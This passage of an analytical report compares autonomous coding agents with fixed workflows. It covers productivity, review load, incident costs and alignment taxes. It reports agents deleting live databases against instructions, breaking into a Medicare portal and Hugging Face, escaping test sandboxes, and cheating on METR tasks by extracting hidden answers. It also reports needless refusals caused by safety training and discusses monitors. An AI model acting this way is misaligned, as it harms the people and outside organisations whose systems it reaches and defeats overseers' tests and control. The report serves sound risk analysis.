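This matters for any gap measured per task. The firm's agent fixes 75 of 100 bugs and its workflow fixes 60, so the agent leads by 25%. If each fix becomes a pull request and people's time stays the same, the lead shrinks to about 16% in projects updated and 11% in releases. The benchmark gap therefore overstates how much finished software the firm would lose by choosing the workflow. These figures are uncertain, because Demirer and colleagues fitted two parameters to five data points and describe their model as highly stylised.

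The ranking can reverse if reviewers are the bottleneck. In the earlier accounts, a programmer needed 3 minutes to review a workflow's patch and 5 minutes to review an agent's. An hour of review then covers 20 workflow patches, of which 12 are good, or 12 agent patches, of which 9 are good. A firm with plenty of bugs and only one reviewer would therefore get a third more fixes from the workflow.

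More releases may not mean more useful software either. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet.

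### One company's target of doubling output

The pressure on reviewers is easier to see within a single firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer in June 2025 set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

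Output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But output across the company was also rising for other reasons, and early adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues before they used AI. He et al. therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption, using 113 developers who never adopted the tools to help estimate the company-wide trend. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. This combines a jump of about 12% at adoption with a gain that grew as developers used the tools more.

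The size of this effect is uncertain. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted estimate average gains of 14% and 18%, but neither estimate is significant at the 5% level. The gain was 44% in repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, so a firm with an old codebase can expect a smaller gain. None of these methods can rule out that developers also changed how they worked at the moment they adopted AI.

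The study counts the first use of either Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, or Claude Code as one event, so it does not compare degrees of autonomy. It does show that the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests.

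These figures allow a rough estimate of how much stricter review would have reduced the number of pull requests. The number with a human comment grew by a factor of about 1.7 (3.1 × 21/39). If reviewers had still commented on 39% of pull requests, but on no more in total than they actually did, overall volume could have grown only by a factor of 1.7 instead of 3.1, which is 46% fewer pull requests. In practice, reviewers might have made more time for comments if the company had required them.

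The weaker checks did no visible harm at the company. The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly, although reverts miss many defects and don't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. He and colleagues include the move to automated review in their estimate of AI's effect, so the factor of 1.46 may partly reflect less human oversight. A firm that kept its old review process could gain less.

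The gain came with a rise in spending on Claude Code, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The April figure works out to roughly $19 per pull request. The agents on software repair benchmarks usually cost a few dollars or less per problem. The difference may come partly from larger changes and from sessions that never led to a pull request.

He and colleagues found that developers at the company gained more as they accumulated experience with the tools, but could not separate this from the release of better models. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. These adopters' gains fell, levelled off until late 2025, and rose sharply after the release of Claude Opus 4.5. This pattern suggests that better models mattered more than practice. If it holds, the gap between agents and simpler tools is likely to keep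 widening as models improve.

### Who uses agents, and for which tasks

Randomised trials avoid comparing keen adopters with everyone else, but they have their own selection problem. In a trial by Becker and colleagues, described in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), developers using Cursor took 19% longer on their tasks, though they believed they had been faster. They used its agent interactively, so the trial does not measure autonomous work, and the agent was weak by current standards.

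In a newer trial, many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR (2026) thinks this probably makes the measured speed-up too low, since the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse. It also considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who run several agents at once. This affects estimates for autonomous agents most, because running several at once is one of their main advantages.

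*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (2026) compared whole projects and found that autonomous agents brought meaningful gains in speed only to those that had not used AI tools before. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by about 18% and code complexity by about 35%. On this evidence, a project that already uses an AI code editor would lose little speed by not adopting autonomous agents. But projects that adopted AI early may differ from the rest, for instance by having older code or stricter review.

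*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in open-source projects that adopted Cursor, with faster development for a time but more complex code in the long run.

Users also change which tasks they hand over. Demirer and colleagues cite Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi (2026), who found that Cursor users sent its agent 44% more messages a week after the releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with the increase concentrated in complex tasks. If people give better agents harder work, the agents can become more valuable without succeeding at a higher rate. So a firm that compares the success rates of its agent and its workflow on the tasks staff choose to give each could greatly underestimate the performance gap.

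### A model of AI that works alone or only assists

The field studies cover individual developers and firms. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, examine how output and wages across a whole economy would differ if AI could work alone rather than only assist people.

In their model, people differ in knowledge, and each has a fixed amount of time. A person can solve a problem if their knowledge exceeds its difficulty. Someone who is stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, which takes up the helper's time. Firms therefore give routine work to less knowledgeable people and keep experts for the hard cases. AI turns computing power, which is plentiful compared with human time, into agents that all have the same knowledge. Autonomous agents can work on problems themselves or give advice, while non-autonomous agents can only give advice.

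In a hypothetical example, an expert can solve 80% of problems, an AI agent can solve the easiest 60%, and there is enough computing power to run 100 agents. Each person and each agent can attempt one problem a day. Helping with a problem takes the expert a tenth of a day.

- **If AI can only assist**, it knows nothing the expert doesn't. The expert solves 0.8 problems a day on average, and the computing power sits idle.
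- **If AI can work alone**, each agent gets stuck on 40% of its problems. The expert can therefore support 25 agents (1 / (0.1 × 0.4)), which between them solve 20 problems a day. The other 75 agents solve 45 without help, for a total of 65.

An AI assistant doubles the share of problems a beginner can solve from 30% to 60%, but autonomous agents compete for the same routine work and push down the beginner's pay. Ide and Talamàs show that output is higher with autonomous AI, which mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable. Autonomous AI makes the least knowledgeable worse off only if it is at the level of routine workers. If it matches the experts, the least knowledgeable also gain, because they can get cheap help with hard problems. A rule that limited AI to assisting would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output.

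The output result is theoretical and follows almost directly from the assumptions. A firm with an autonomous agent can still use it only as an adviser, so the extra option should not reduce output. Gwern's argument that the best agent can always match the best tool uses the same reasoning and has the same weakness, since real agents sometimes do worse than simpler designs.

The model also assumes that an agent detects when it is stuck and asks for help, but real agents often submit wrong answers that look finished. Demirer and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption, that AI output has no value until a person has reviewed it. In the example, if the expert had to spend a tenth of a day on every problem, the expert could cover only 10 agents, which would solve 8 problems a day instead of 65. That is still ten times what the expert could do alone, but most of the gain from autonomy disappears.

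The company that He and colleagues studied falls between the two assumptions. The share of changes that a person commented on fell by almost half and the revert rate did not rise, which suggests much of the agents' work was usable without close review. Ide and Talamàs compare only the direction of the effects, so their model cannot be used to estimate how much output a country would lose by limiting AI to an assisting role.

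## Agent errors and incidents in the accounts

The accounts so far include every bug the agent fails to fix, but not the harm it does while working. If it deletes a table of customer records while testing a correct patch, a benchmark that checks only the patch would count that run as a success, even though the firm would have to rebuild the table.

A single call can only return a bad answer, which the user can throw away. An agent with access to live systems can delete data, break into someone else's system, or change something that nobody checks for months. Success rates don't measure this harm, and neither does pass^k, which measures only how consistently a design succeeds.

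### Expected loss per run

The missing entry is the expected loss per run:

Λ = Σ<sub>j</sub> q<sub>j</sub> · D<sub>j</sub>

Here q<sub>j</sub> is the chance that a run causes an incident of type j, such as a deleted database, and D<sub>j</sub> is the average damage from such an incident. A full account adds Λ to the cost of model calls, review and rework.

With the programmer's time included, the agent cost $100 less than the workflow per 100 bugs, or $1 less per run. If in 20,000 runs the agent causes one $20,000 incident that the workflow would not have caused, the extra expected loss is $1 per run, which cancels that saving.

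The firm could easily miss this. If the true rate is 1 incident in 20,000 runs, the firm has a 37% chance of seeing none in 20,000 runs. After n runs without an incident, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. After 20,000 such runs, the expected loss could still be as high as $3 per run, and the firm would need about 60,000 to show that the loss is below $1.

Rare, very large losses make averages even less reliable. The table gives invented rates for an agent that causes three kinds of incident.

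| Incident | Chance per run | Damage | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted files, recovered from a backup | 1 in 1,000 | $200 | $0.20 |
| Outage of a live service | 1 in 20,000 | $5,000 | $0.25 |
| Breach of another company's systems | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1.00 |
| Total | | | $1.45 |

Out of 100 firms that each run this agent 20,000 times, about 98 never see a breach. Their records show a loss of about $0.45 per run, so the agent looks 55 cents cheaper than the workflow, although on average it costs 45 cents more. The other two firms lose a million dollars each, or $50 per run, so they overestimate the average loss and would probably decide never to use an agent again.

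Some losses are also too large for a firm to absorb, and an average over many firms is of little use to a firm that suffers one. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian data breaches, including a cyberattack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription service. The attack exposed information on about 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration.

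### Deleted data

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which companies' own agents caused harm with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the study, Cyera reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies and 137 involved actual damage, 65 of them through deleted data. Cyera sells data security, so it has an interest in a high count. Firms keep many incidents private, and nobody knows how many agent runs the reports came from, so the rate of damage can't be calculated from the study.

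The deletions usually harmed the people who had deployed the agents. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an app with it and had told it to change nothing. He recovered the data. In April 2026, RIAMO reports, an agent at a company called PocketOS deleted the working database and its backups within seconds. In a separate case, an internal agent at Amazon's cloud business disabled part of a live system for about 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a smaller case in which Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes while updating page numbers. The professor recovered them from Dropbox.

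The harm from an agent error can depend more on whether a backup works than on what the agent does. Sources told a Swedish newspaper that an agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The backup had failed, so the production company has to recut the season from raw footage. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the work will probably involve hundreds of people. The broadcast has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027. The agent's role is disputed. The broadcaster blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A person may have deleted the files or given an agent permission to delete them, and whether this counts as an agent incident depends on which happened.

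### Breaches of other organisations

In three cases that became public in 2026, agents entered systems belonging to organisations that had not deployed them.

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, after being denied some information. It retrieved public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no sign that it had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of agent runs, but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September. The agency's staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The government then set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, and the responsible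 minister asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on cybersecurity tasks with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents escaped their isolated environment, coordinated with one another, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, where they took limited private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they were mainly trying to find answers to their tasks, and that the effort did not improve their scores.

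OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. At one organisation, Claude reached several hundred rows of live data. In another incident, it published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's infrastructure.

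Outsiders paid part of the cost in each case.

| Case | Cost to outsiders | Cost to the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Taskforce, forensic investigation, moving the data | Retrospective review of agent runs |
| Hugging Face | Loss of private data and credentials at Hugging Face; four other services also affected | Investigation, two weeks of paused training, extra monitoring |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Stolen credentials, exposed data, harmful code on 15 systems | Review of 141,006 runs, stopped evaluations |

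A firm that counts only its own costs will underestimate D. If a customer bears three-quarters of the $20,000 incident and never recovers the money, the firm records an expected loss of 25 cents per run. The agent then looks 75 cents cheaper per run than the workflow, even though it saves nothing once the customer's loss is included.

Unnoticed incidents make the measured rate too low. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions, and the Australian government learned of its breach from OpenAI 12 weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May a team saw the company's agents gain internet access they should not have had.

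### The cost of responding

Responding to an incident can cost an AI company more than the direct damage. Outside experts put the computing cost of OpenAI's investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and reports significant costs and delays to its research, but gives no total. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw evidence of a problem. According to an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), it also temporarily halted training.

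OpenAI now uses AI models to monitor its more capable agents during training and testing. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. At that rate, monitoring would add $0.40 to each of the firm's $2.00 agent runs and cut the agent's $1 advantage by 40%. It would pay for itself if it prevented one $20,000 incident in every 50,000 runs.

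### Published rates

Anthropic's review comes closest to a published incident rate. Six of the 141,006 runs reached real organisations, or about 1 in 23,500. If the firm's agent had this rate, its $1 advantage would disappear once the average incident cost about $23,500. But four of the six runs hit the same organisation in the same test, so it is better to count three independent incidents, which gives a rate of 1 in 47,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000.

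The rate may not apply to bug repair. The models had instructions to attack a target and ran without the usual safeguards, which makes a breach more likely than in ordinary coding. But a coding agent often has permission to change live data, so it could cause more deletions than a model in a test environment.

Other published figures differ widely because they count different things:

- IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. That is at most about 1 alert in 10,000 runs.
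- Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, puts the number of problematic incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic in the tens of thousands. The count includes failed attempts and deliberate tests, and most of the incidents caused no known harm outside the companies.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment, Mills also reports. Anthropic had designed the tasks so that the model could not solve them any other way.

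A low incident rate in one setting is little assurance of safety in another. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach, so the coding figures could not have indicated the risk. The choice of denominator also changes how large the same loss looks. A $15 million investigation costs less than a cent per run when spread over the billions of runs that OpenAI reviewed. Even $4 million is about $4,500 per task when divided among the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the breach.

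None of these sources gives a rate per hour of agent work, which would be more useful for comparing short and long tasks. If incidents occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of at least one in T hours is 1 − e<sup>−λT</sup>. When the risk is small, an incident is therefore about 240 times as likely in a forty-hour job as in a ten-minute one. The real risk probably rises faster than this with task length, because OpenAI found that agents took more dangerous steps as they spent more effort on tasks they could not solve. The 198 tasks (22% of the 898) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed while coordinating the breach.

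The firm could set a time limit on each run as a precaution. The agent fails on 25 of its 100 bugs, and the longest runs, in which it tries the most drastic measures, are likely to be among those failures. Stopping those runs would lose few successful patches and might remove a large share of the risk. Nobody appears to have tested this on ordinary coding work.

### Scoring runs that cheat

Misconduct can also raise an agent's measured performance. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to improve its score. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

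METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. The table shows each value and the success rate it implies on eight-hour tasks, using the logistic formula with the β ≈ 0.84 calculated earlier for Claude Mythos Preview. The last column compares the agent with the earlier hypothetical workflow, which had a four-hour horizon and solved 36% of eight-hour tasks.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Implied success at 8 hours | Lead over the invented workflow |
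|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 57% | 21 points |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 86% | 50 points |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 95% | Over 59 points |

The apparent benefit of autonomy almost triples if cheating is counted as success rather than failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos when cheating counts as failure. If cheating counts as success, the model can do nearly seven weeks of human work.

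METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. For a firm, this is the most sensible of the three options, because a patch that passes the tests by exploiting them does not fix the bug. The rule may understate the model's ability, since a run that cheated might have succeeded without cheating. Discarding the cheating runs is worse because it removes all the data on several long tasks, and long tasks determine the horizon. METR does not consider any of the three resulting values robust. It also notes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

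Even the standard rule is too lenient for the firm's accounts, because it gives a run in which the agent cheats the same zero as one in which it reports failure. A reported failure costs $30 to fix by hand. A cheating run looks finished, so the programmer is more likely to miss the failure, and missing it costs $300 in the earlier example. A study could report honest and disguised failures separately so that readers can price them differently. This would also improve the comparison with a fixed workflow, which may have no access to the test files and so be unable to cheat in the same way.

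### The difference in risk

Bounded designs also cause incidents. A workflow that merges its own patches every night can put a bad change into live code, and a programmer who fixes a bug by hand can delete a table. The comparison should therefore use Λ<sub>A</sub> − Λ<sub>B</sub>, the agent's expected loss minus the bounded design's. The agent remains cheaper as long as this difference is below $1.

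Human error affects the calculation because the workflow leaves people more work than the agent does. Suppose a programmer causes a $20,000 incident once in every 10,000 bugs fixed by hand, an expected loss of $2 per manual fix. The workflow leaves 40 of 100 bugs to the programmer and the agent leaves 25, so the expected loss from human error, averaged over all 100, is $0.80 per bug with the workflow and $0.50 with the agent. The agent's own incidents could then cost up to $1.30 more per run than the workflow's before the agent lost its advantage.

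An agent's risk has to be compared with the risk of whatever would otherwise do the same job. In the Medicare incident, the alternative was a person, or a bounded design, researching medical spending. Either would almost certainly have stopped when the portal refused the request, so using an agent added nearly all the risk. Comparing the incident with the worst Australian data breaches instead makes it look harmless, because the agent took no patient records.

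Human approval reduces the difference less than one estimate suggests. RIAMO reports Cyera's estimate that requiring a person to confirm irreversible actions would have prevented most of Cyera's 344 cases. That assumes the person reads the request and refuses. In Anthropic's experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous command. At that rate, having a person review all 30 commands per bug would cost $5 and cut the firm's $1.00 of expected loss by 14 cents. If only two commands needed approval, review would cost about 33 cents and would have to stop a third of incidents to break even.

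Limiting what the agent can reach may work better. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. Running the model with the public ChatGPT scaffold and system prompt could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction would lower the firm's expected loss from $1.00 to one cent per run, and even with 40 cents of monitoring, the agent would be 59 cents cheaper than the workflow. However, OpenAI measured this itself, on one evaluation and for one kind of harm. A coding agent that must be allowed to change a database can also still delete it.

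Newer models may also behave better without such limits, but the evidence is limited. In Anthropic's three incidents, the oldest model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped once it was sure the target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated cases. Also, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mainly on one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time.

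## Architectural cost and the alignment tax of training methods

Besides limiting what an agent can reach, developers train models to avoid causing harm. The capability lost through this training is the alignment tax mentioned earlier, which some researchers call a safety tax. A careless experimenter can mistake it for architectural cost.

### Where the term comes from

The EA Forum encyclopaedia entry *Alignment tax* defines the tax as the extra cost of making AI aligned, relative to the cost of building unaligned AI. It credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax. People can find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups to coordinate, or they can reduce it, by favouring algorithms that are easier to align or making existing ones easier to align.

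Christiano set this out in a talk in April 2020, but the idea is older. The reading list in *Alignment tax* includes a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, whose title claims that aligning an advanced AI "adds significant development time". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) names Askell and colleagues (2021) as the first to study the effect.

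### Three taxes and two kinds of competitiveness

Jan Leike, who worked on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, separates three costs:

- **Performance tax.** The aligned model scores lower on some capability than the unaligned one.
- **Development tax.** The developer spends researcher time, computing power and money on human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost.
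- **Time-to-deployment tax.** Customers wait longer for the model. Alignment training took about nine months for GPT-3, and later about three, because OpenAI could reuse its code and data.

Leike prefers to express the performance tax as the extra computing needed when the model is used. If the aligned model needs two attempts to match one attempt by the unaligned model, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30% (Leike's own figure for this case, 40%, appears not to subtract the attempt that the unaligned model also needs). Architectural cost can be expressed in the same unit. In the earlier example, fixing 70 bugs cost the firm a third more without the agent, a 33% tax.

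The acceptable alignment tax depends on how a system is used. Leike thinks even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch models. For AI systems that do alignment research, he argues, a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable. If the research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget without the tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. The same reasoning suggests that a safety team could accept a far more expensive bounded design than a software firm could.

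Hubinger (2020) draws a related distinction in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A proposal is *training competitive* if a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that lead, and *performance competitive* if the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI. Safety training can fail either test, but a bounded design that uses an existing model automatically passes the first, so any loss of competitiveness is in performance.

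One of Hubinger's proposals is to train a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Hubinger expects the result to be performance competitive if people can always break a hard task into easier ones. Fixed workflows depend on a similar condition.

### What safety training has cost

The alignment tax was modest in early measurements. Leike reports that the first version of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but mixing GPT-3's original training data into the later training repaired most of the loss. The tax was negative when measured by human preference, since people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*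 (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering after training on human feedback. Merging models was the best remedy, though a slight loss remained.

Reasoning models had much larger losses. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained each of three open reasoning models on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. Responses in the DirectRefusal data set contained a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, while those in SafeChain contained long chains of thought. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

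| Model | Safety training | GPQA accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| | SafeChain | 54.6% | 42.1% |
| | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |
| | DirectRefusal | 34.9% | 1.2% |

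All three models started from the same ordinary model, which scored 40.4% on GPQA before any reasoning training. DirectRefusal therefore erased the entire gain from reasoning training, probably because it taught the models to think briefly. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered accuracy by 8 points without improving safety. DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight GPUs, so its development tax was tiny, but its performance tax was 15 to 23 points.

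These figures come from a deliberately simple training method, and the measure of harm is crude. One example that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful is a question about a Spanish swear word. Better methods cost less. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, compare several on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where five rival methods lowered the average score on maths, coding and knowledge tests by 2.0 to 5.6 points. They define the tax as

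T = max(0, J(θ<sub>0</sub>) − J(θ))

where J is reasoning performance, θ<sub>0</sub> is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it. Unlike architectural cost, this quantity can never be negative.

Their own method trains on safety and reasoning tasks together. At each step it calculates one direction of change that would improve safety, g<sub>s</sub>, and one that would improve reasoning, g<sub>r</sub>. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, it replaces the safety direction with

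g<sub>s</sub> − (⟨g<sub>s</sub>, g<sub>r</sub>⟩ / ‖g<sub>r</sub>‖²) g<sub>r</sub>

This removes the part of the safety update that would undo reasoning. With g<sub>r</sub> = (1, 0) and g<sub>s</sub> = (−3, 4), the corrected direction is (0, 4), which keeps four-fifths of the safety update's length and, to a first approximation, does not reduce reasoning ability.

Sun and colleagues claim that this effectively eliminates the tax, and on average it nearly does. The 7B model's average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average reasoning score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. Reasoning improved slightly in the 1.5B and 14B models. The 671B DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Some losses on individual benchmarks were larger than the averages suggest, with the 7B model falling from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding benchmark.

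The reasoning tests also don't measure needless refusals, which are an alignment tax on customers whose legitimate requests look alarming. The original 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts that look suspicious, while the trained version refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless prompts lowered this to 22.3%. Judging by its safety scores, the version with the good reasoning average is the one that refused 47.7%.

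### The monitorability tax

A developer can also use extra computing power to make a model easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well one model, the monitor, can predict another's behaviour by reading its output, including its chain of thought. The score is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 80% of bad behaviour and correctly clears 95% of good behaviour scores 0.76, and one that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25.

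OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied a hundredfold, gave them the same reinforcement learning, and ran each at many levels of reasoning effort. It then compared their monitorability at equal scores on science, maths and programming tests. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and a monitor can predict the smaller model's behaviour better. The smaller model needs more compute overall, and OpenAI calls the extra inference a "monitorability tax". It also uses the term for the small loss in capability compared with spending the same extra compute on longer reasoning by the larger model.

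Suppose the larger model uses 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, which costs one cent, and the smaller one needs 5,000 tokens at $3 per million, which costs 1.5 cents. The tax is 50%. If the bug-fixing firm paid that rate on both designs, an agent run would rise from $2.00 to $3.00 and a workflow run from $0.50 to $0.75. The agent's advantage per bug, including the programmer's time, would shrink from $1 to 25 cents.

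These prices are invented, and OpenAI's results are limited because the company trained each model only once, tested capability on tasks close to the training data, and did not count the extra waiting time.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, the source of these results, Guan, Wang and colleagues call reasoning effort a deployment choice. The monitorability tax therefore resembles architectural cost, since users incur it at each use and can stop incurring it. Developers may be able to shift part of it to training, however. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, and improved it on three benchmarks in models that had not.

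### How the two costs differ

| | Architectural cost | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|
| Where people pay it | At each use | In training, and again at each use if the model lost ability |
| Can a user reverse it? | Yes, by changing the scaffold | Not on a hosted model; someone with the weights can retrain it |
| Does it vary with task length? | Probably a lot | Almost unmeasured |
| Who bears it? | The firm that chose the design | The developer and every customer |
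| What does it buy? | Limits on what any model can do | A model less inclined to do harm |

Architectural limits are easy to reverse, which is both an advantage and a weakness. A firm can restrict the agent on its customer database and let it act freely on a test copy, but a hurried programmer can also switch off the approval step, as many Claude Code users have done. Safety training is harder for a customer to remove, though developers can weaken it by accident. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, reasoning training raised the share of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4% for s1.1-32B.

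The alignment tax may also grow with task length, but Huang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues didn't test long agent tasks. If safety training lowered an agent's chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 99%, almost nobody would notice on a short question. Over 100 steps with no error correction, its chance of success would fall from 61% to the 37% calculated earlier.

Safety training that prevents other people's misuse also reduces performance for a customer who only wants help with maths. An architectural limit puts the burden on the firm whose system creates the risk, which is arguably fairer, but outsiders harmed by an agent can't make a firm adopt such a limit.

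Architectural limits and training also fail differently. A workflow without database access prevents the model from deleting a table of customer records, however the model was trained. It can't prevent the model from writing a patch with a hidden flaw that a reviewer then accepts. Training could prevent both the deletion and the flawed patch, if it worked.

### How experiments confuse them

Developers now train models inside agent loops. A model trained this way may do badly in a fixed workflow that demands a finished patch at once, because the format is unfamiliar. The reverse happened with Kimi-Dev, which became a worse agent after reinforcement learning on pipeline stages until it had further training. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* concludes that the benefit of multi-agent scaffolds depended more on the model's family than on its capability, which is what different training practices at different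 companies would produce.

To check, the firm could give the model the same small amount of training on the workflow's format and on the agent's. If the workflow then fixed 68 bugs instead of 60 and the agent still fixed 75, unfamiliarity with the format would account for 8 of the 15 points. Whether to count those 8 points depends on the decision. A firm that must buy an existing model will lose them. A regulator who required workflows could expect developers to train models to use them, so the lasting performance loss would be nearer 7 points.

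Needless refusals can also make a performance loss caused by safety training look like a weakness of the architecture. For example, one call in a workflow might receive only the instruction to write a script that crashes the date function, and refuse because it can't see the bug report that explains the request. Agents take more steps, so they have more chances to refuse. With an independent 1% chance of a needless refusal at each of 30 steps, 26% of runs would contain at least one.

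Training can also lower a benchmark score without reducing any useful ability. If a test counts cheating as success, a model trained not to cheat scores lower, and the difference looks like an alignment tax.

### A two-by-two experiment

Researchers could separate architectural cost from the alignment tax by testing the same model with and without safety training, running each version both as an agent and in a workflow. The figures below are invented and show bugs fixed per 100 and harmful incidents per 10,000 runs in a sealed test environment.

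| | Autonomous agent | Fixed workflow | Architectural cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 78 fixed, 20 incidents | 62 fixed, 2 incidents | 16 points |
| With safety training | 75 fixed, 4 incidents | 60 fixed, 1 incident | 15 points |
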